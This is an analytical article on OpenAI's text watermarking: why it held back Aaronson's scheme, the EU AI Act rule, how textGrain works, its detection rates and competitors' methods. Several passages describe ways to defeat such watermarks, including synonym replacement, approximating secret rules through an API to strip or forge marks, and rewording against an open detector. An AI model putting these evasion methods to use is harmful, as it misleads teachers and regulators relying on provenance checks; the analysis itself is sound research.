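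The harm OpenAI described arises when the detector correctly identifies text from ChatGPT. Suppose a student works out an argument herself, writes it in rough English and asks ChatGPT to polish it. The model chooses many of the final words, so the detector may find the watermark, just as it would if ChatGPT had written the whole essay. The result doesn't show who had the ideas. A teacher who treats every positive result as cheating would punish her unfairly, and this would happen more often to people who need more help with their English.

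The concern is legitimate, although OpenAI published no figures on how large the effect could be. But it's a stronger argument for clear rules about language help and against automatic penalties than for keeping the watermark off everyone's text. Withholding the watermark also left schools with classifiers, which can flag the same students' writing even when they used no AI.

The third reason was that even a low false positive rate produces many errors at scale. If a detector wrongly flags one text in 1,000, a million human-written essays will produce about 1,000 false accusations. OpenAI had also already learned from its classifier that people could readily ignore a warning.

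But the owner of a watermark can choose a stricter threshold. In theory, the amount of text Aaronson's detector needs grows only logarithmically as the allowed error rate falls, so going from one error in 1,000 to one in a million takes about twice as much text. In the 400-token example above, with every choice open, a threshold of 500 would wrongly flag about two unmarked texts in a million and still catch nearly all the watermarked ones. Actual writing has less entropy. It also repeats itself, and a repeated phrase gets the same scores each time, which can make a chance result look stronger than it is. OpenAI would therefore have had to test its error rate on a lot of human writing and decline to judge short passages. It seems capable of both, given that it had already called the method highly accurate.

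OpenAI was looking into signed metadata as an alternative for text, and said it would have no false positives. Metadata may be useful for whole documents, but it would fail as soon as a student copied the words into an essay. That makes it an odd replacement for a watermark whose main fault was that people could remove it.

Finally, OpenAI said it had put audio and visual content first because many people considered it riskier. That order was reasonable in 2024, since a convincing fake photograph or voice could do damage that a paragraph of fluent text probably couldn't, and the 2023 White House commitments did not cover text. But it better explains leaving a text watermark unfinished than holding back one that had been ready for a year. The person who spoke of "pressing a button" may have made the launch sound too easy, since OpenAI would also have needed to decide who could use the detector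 and how to handle disputed results.

### The fear of losing users

OpenAI's update did not mention customers, but Aaronson has said that concern about them played a large part in the decision. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, he said the company worried "among other things" that customers would hate watermarking and leave for a competitor. The following August, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he wrote, more strongly, that OpenAI's leaders were "worried mostly about risks to the product".

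Aaronson was in a good position to know, although as the scheme's inventor he also had a stake in seeing it used. His account fits the Journal's report that employees were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users, and it fits the survey in which OpenAI had asked users about this risk. The stated reasons may still have been sincere. People inside a company can believe that a tool might hurt both non-native speakers and sales, and their worry about sales may well make the concern for non-native speakers more persuasive.

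The commercial worry isn't purely selfish either, because if students moved to a chatbot without a watermark, OpenAI would lose business and teachers would be no better off. For this reason, Willison called watermarking ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. Aaronson saw this as a collective-action problem and hoped California would solve it by requiring every company to watermark, but the state's law left out text.

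OpenAI had options short of a public launch. Google put a similar watermark in its Gemini models and tightly restricted who could check for it, which gave users less reason to leave but made the watermark of little use to teachers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's staff discussed giving the detector to educators, or to companies that help schools identify AI-written work. Such a trial could have measured false accusations and evasion in real classrooms. OpenAI relied largely on predictions in its arguments about both.

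At a meeting in early June 2024, OpenAI decided to look at less controversial alternatives to the text watermark. It wanted a plan by that autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject. The Decoder reported that without one, the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors".

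## The text watermark OpenAI introduced in the EU in 2026

OpenAI began marking text because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. The article requires companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of systems already on the EU market before that date until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

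The Act doesn't prescribe a watermark. According to *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026), the Act's preamble lists metadata, cryptographic proofs, logging and fingerprints as well as watermarks, and the method has to be robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

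The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), the code makes an imperceptible watermark a basic requirement and states that free text cannot carry metadata as an image file can. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI was not on the list in late September, though Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign.

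### OpenAI's plan and its progress

When OpenAI backed the Code, it said it was working to extend its marks to text. On 5 October it announced textGrain, a text watermark it said it was introducing "to comply with the EU AI Act". Over the following weeks, OpenAI would add the watermark to text from ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, on both free and paid plans. The default would not change elsewhere. API customers in any country could turn the watermark on for certain models, and OpenAI was working with the cloud companies that resell its models so that their customers could use it too. Rijo points out that OpenAI's documents don't name the API models or explain which ChatGPT and Codex output is eligible.

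The announcement came two months after the rule took effect, which fits the law if ChatGPT counts as an existing system. It's less clear how the extension applies to a new model in an existing product. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, promised to mark the output of every model launched on or after 2 August, starting on the day of its launch.

On 6 November Hamamoto could not confirm that OpenAI's watermark had reached individual users. OpenAI had promised to release textGrain as open source and to add details to its technical report "in the coming weeks". It isn't clear whether either has happened. Two other groups have compared textGrain with their own watermarks, so they had enough detail to do so, from either the report or code.

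### How textGrain works

The technical report has nine authors. The first is Xiang Li, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and the corresponding author is Weijie Su, a statistician there who joined OpenAI on leave in 2026. Both had spent years studying how best to detect Aaronson's watermark.

textGrain is meant to fix a weakness in that scheme. With a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always lead to the same next token, so someone who sends a prompt five times to choose the best answer could get the same answer each time. textGrain limits how much of the randomness in the model's choice of tokens the key can control.

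The limit is an "entropy budget" between 0 and 1, the share of the entropy in each choice that the key may remove, averaged over keys. At 0 the model writes normally and there is no watermark. A higher budget makes the watermark easier to detect and repeated answers more alike. *TextSeal2* (2026), which describes a competing watermark, proves that no method of this kind can yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes, so some loss of variety is unavoidable.

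According to 机器之心, the report illustrates the method with a text that begins "The morning was". The model has six candidates for the next word. The method first uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort them at random into three blocks: {warm, calm}, with a total probability of 0.40, {cold, sunny}, with 0.35, and {mild, bright}, with 0.25. Grouping the words keeps the calculation manageable, because a real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens.

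The server then builds a table with one row for each block and a fixed number of equally likely columns. Each column holds a different set of probabilities for the three blocks, but averaged across the columns they must equal the original 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The server also uses the key to assign a random-looking score to every cell. It then uses optimal transport to move as much probability as the budget permits towards the high-scoring cells.

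Finally, the key selects a column. In the example, that column gives the blocks probabilities of 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. The server picks a block using those probabilities, then picks a word from it in proportion to the words' original probabilities. "Cold" originally had 0.25 of its block's total of 0.35, or five-sevenths, so its probability is now five-sevenths of 0.69, about 0.49.

| Word | Block | Original probability | Probability with this key |
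|---|---|---|---|
| warm | {warm, calm} | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| calm | {warm, calm} | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cold | {cold, sunny} | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| sunny | {cold, sunny} | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| mild | {mild, bright} | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| bright | {mild, bright} | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The key makes "cold" about twice as likely, but the model can still write any of the six words. The entropy of this choice falls by about a fifth, whereas Aaronson's scheme would reduce it to zero. A different key might favour "warm", but the probability of "cold" averaged over all keys is still 0.25.

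To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the blocks, scores and columns, then looks up the score of the cell that each word fell into. In marked text, high scores come up more often than they would by chance. The detector converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the results with the same formula as Aaronson's detector. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities.

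### How often the detector finds it

OpenAI set a target false positive rate of 1% for its detector. On passages about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. OpenAI ran several standard benchmarks on its Astra model with the watermark on and found no meaningful drop in performance.

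Editing easily weakens the watermark. When OpenAI tested texts of 400 tokens, detection fell from 92% to 66% after it replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% after it replaced 25%, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily report (樊, 2026). Detection falls so steeply because one new word spoils several scores. If each score depended on five tokens, as in Aaronson's 2023 version, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random would leave only about 24% of the scores intact. textGrain may use a different number, but edits affect it in the same way.

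Suppose someone checks 1,000 texts of this length, of which 100 came from ChatGPT with the watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, however much the marked ones have changed:

| Words replaced in the marked texts | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 9 | 9% |
| 10% | 66 | 9 | 12% |
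| 25% | 17 | 9 | 35% |

Even the accuracy in the first row isn't high enough to justify disciplining a student based on the detector's result alone. OpenAI could choose a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more watermarked texts.

These rates are also lower than OpenAI's earlier statements might suggest. In 2024 it called its unreleased watermark highly accurate even against paraphrasing. The two systems differ, and OpenAI has not published the older tests, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the entropy budget and how much from harder tests.

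OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including Google's SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that it gave no figures for those comparisons. *TextSeal2* found its own watermark and textGrain roughly equal. In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, the French company Mistral reported that its new watermark beat textGrain, SynthID-Text and TextSeal2 with a similar loss of variety. Its detection rates were 91–95% on texts of 256 tokens, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral was testing its own product, and its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the models and texts were different. But they suggest that a detector with a much lower false positive rate is possible for passages of a few hundred tokens.

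### A theoretical limit

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that heavy editing can make textGrain's watermark undetectable in cases where Aaronson's would still be detectable. They work at the University of Pennsylvania, as do several of textGrain's authors.

They consider a text of *n* tokens and ask what happens as *n* grows without limit. The share of tokens that still carry the watermark after editing shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*p*), so a larger *p* means heavier editing. The model's choices also become more forced: the probability that it picks anything other than the likeliest token shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*q*). A detector can eventually separate marked from unmarked text under these conditions:

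- With Aaronson's scheme, 2*p* + *q* must be less than 1.
- With textGrain, 2*p* + 2*q* must be less than 1, if the number of columns is fixed and the entropy budget doesn't shrink.

If *p* = *q* = 0.3, the first sum is 0.9, so Aaronson's watermark remains detectable, but the second is 1.2, so no detector can reliably find textGrain. In a text of 10,000 tokens, these values mean that about 6% of tokens keep the watermark and the most likely token has a probability of about 94%. When *q* is 0, meaning the choice of token stays uncertain, the two conditions are the same.

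The difference comes from unlikely words. In Aaronson's scheme, an unlikely token is chosen only if its secret number is extremely close to 1, so even a few such tokens are strong evidence. textGrain has a fixed number of columns, which limits how strong the evidence from any one word can be. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the difference to this limit, not to the entropy budget. To show this, they built a toy watermark that removes just as much entropy but can still be detected where textGrain can't. Adding columns as the text grows would help, though OpenAI's method of summing the scores would then miss some text that a better detector could find. The detector they propose uses the same scores, so OpenAI might improve its results without changing the watermark.

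The proof concerns ever longer texts, and it doesn't give a detection rate for a 400-token essay. It also doesn't show that Aaronson's watermark would have done better in OpenAI's synonym test.

### What other companies chose

Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, well before the law applied. The method draws several candidate tokens and runs them through a knockout tournament, in which secret scoring functions decide each round. Google tested it on about 20 million live Gemini responses, and the share that users rated with a thumbs-up changed by 0.01%, Hamamoto reports. Google also released the code (InfoQ, 2026), so other developers can watermark their own models with their own keys, but detecting Gemini's watermark requires Google's key.

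Anthropic's watermark has broader coverage than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic, it applies to all text from supported Claude models, whether through the company's own apps and API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also applies outside the EU, and API customers don't have to request it. Anthropic's detector was still in a private preview in early November, so the two companies were close on detector access.

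Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that Claude's watermark also ends up in text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. OpenAI's watermark is on by default only in the EU, so this problem mainly affects its users there. According to 樊, polishing a sentence or two with an OpenAI model is enough to add the watermark.

Anthropic's decision came close to testing the fear of OpenAI's leaders that users would leave a chatbot with a watermark for one without. For at least two months from August 2026, Claude marked its text and ChatGPT didn't. Mike Masnick of Techdirt linked to a Business Insider report of Claude users cancelling their subscriptions and citing the watermark. Without a count, this could mean a few dozen angry customers or a serious loss. Masnick also observed that people were upset with Anthropic even though Google appeared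 to have been doing something similar already. Google's thumbs-up figures don't settle the matter either, because they measure whether the watermark made answers worse, and people who leave over a watermark presumably object to the idea of it. So far there is no good evidence either way on whether watermarking drives away many users.

### Who may use the detector

Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's text detector, and the company decides case by case. The tool shows only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI offers a public checker for images and audio but not for text, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

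Its own figures support this. Even a correct flag can't show how much of the work a person did. A negative result would be even less informative, because most people outside the EU get ChatGPT text without a watermark.

Li, the technical report's first author, gave 樊 a second reason: an attacker with unlimited access to the detector could keep rewording a text until it passed. This is true, but it matters less here because rewording a quarter of the text already mostly destroys the watermark. The detector would mainly save the attacker some effort by showing when to stop. Li's conditions for wider access are limits on who may use the detector and how often, which would make this attack much slower.

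Restricting access to the detector doesn't prevent every attack. Hamamoto describes a 2024 study in which Jovanović, Staab and Vechev used a public API to approximate secret watermarking rules for under $50. They could then strip the watermark more than 80% of the time, or forge it. They attacked earlier schemes, and textGrain may be more resistant. But OpenAI lets API customers switch textGrain on and off, so anyone can collect marked and unmarked text from the same model to study.

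The objection to OpenAI's policy is that outsiders have to take the company's word for how the deployed system behaves. A user in Paris can't find out whether ChatGPT's answers carry the watermark. A university can't measure the false positive rate on its own students' essays, and a regulator's adviser can't measure the rate without approval. Releasing the code would help people test the method with their own keys, but it wouldn't let them test ChatGPT. Aaronson told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public, as Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*. Ball complains more broadly that a company can fully comply with Article 50(2) while readers learn nothing from the mark.

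OpenAI is right not to give every teacher a detector with a 1% error rate. But that error rate justifies restricting who acts on individual results much more than it justifies withholding the system's overall performance from the public. OpenAI could let the approved researchers publish detection and error rates for text from the live product, even if the results are bad. It could also open a checker that limits daily use, applies a stricter threshold and rejects short passages.

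Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, interprets the Code's second commitment as eventually requiring AI companies to offer free checks to everyone in the EU. This is one blogger's interpretation, but OpenAI has signed the Code, so if Goedecke is right, OpenAI can restrict access to its text detector only temporarily.
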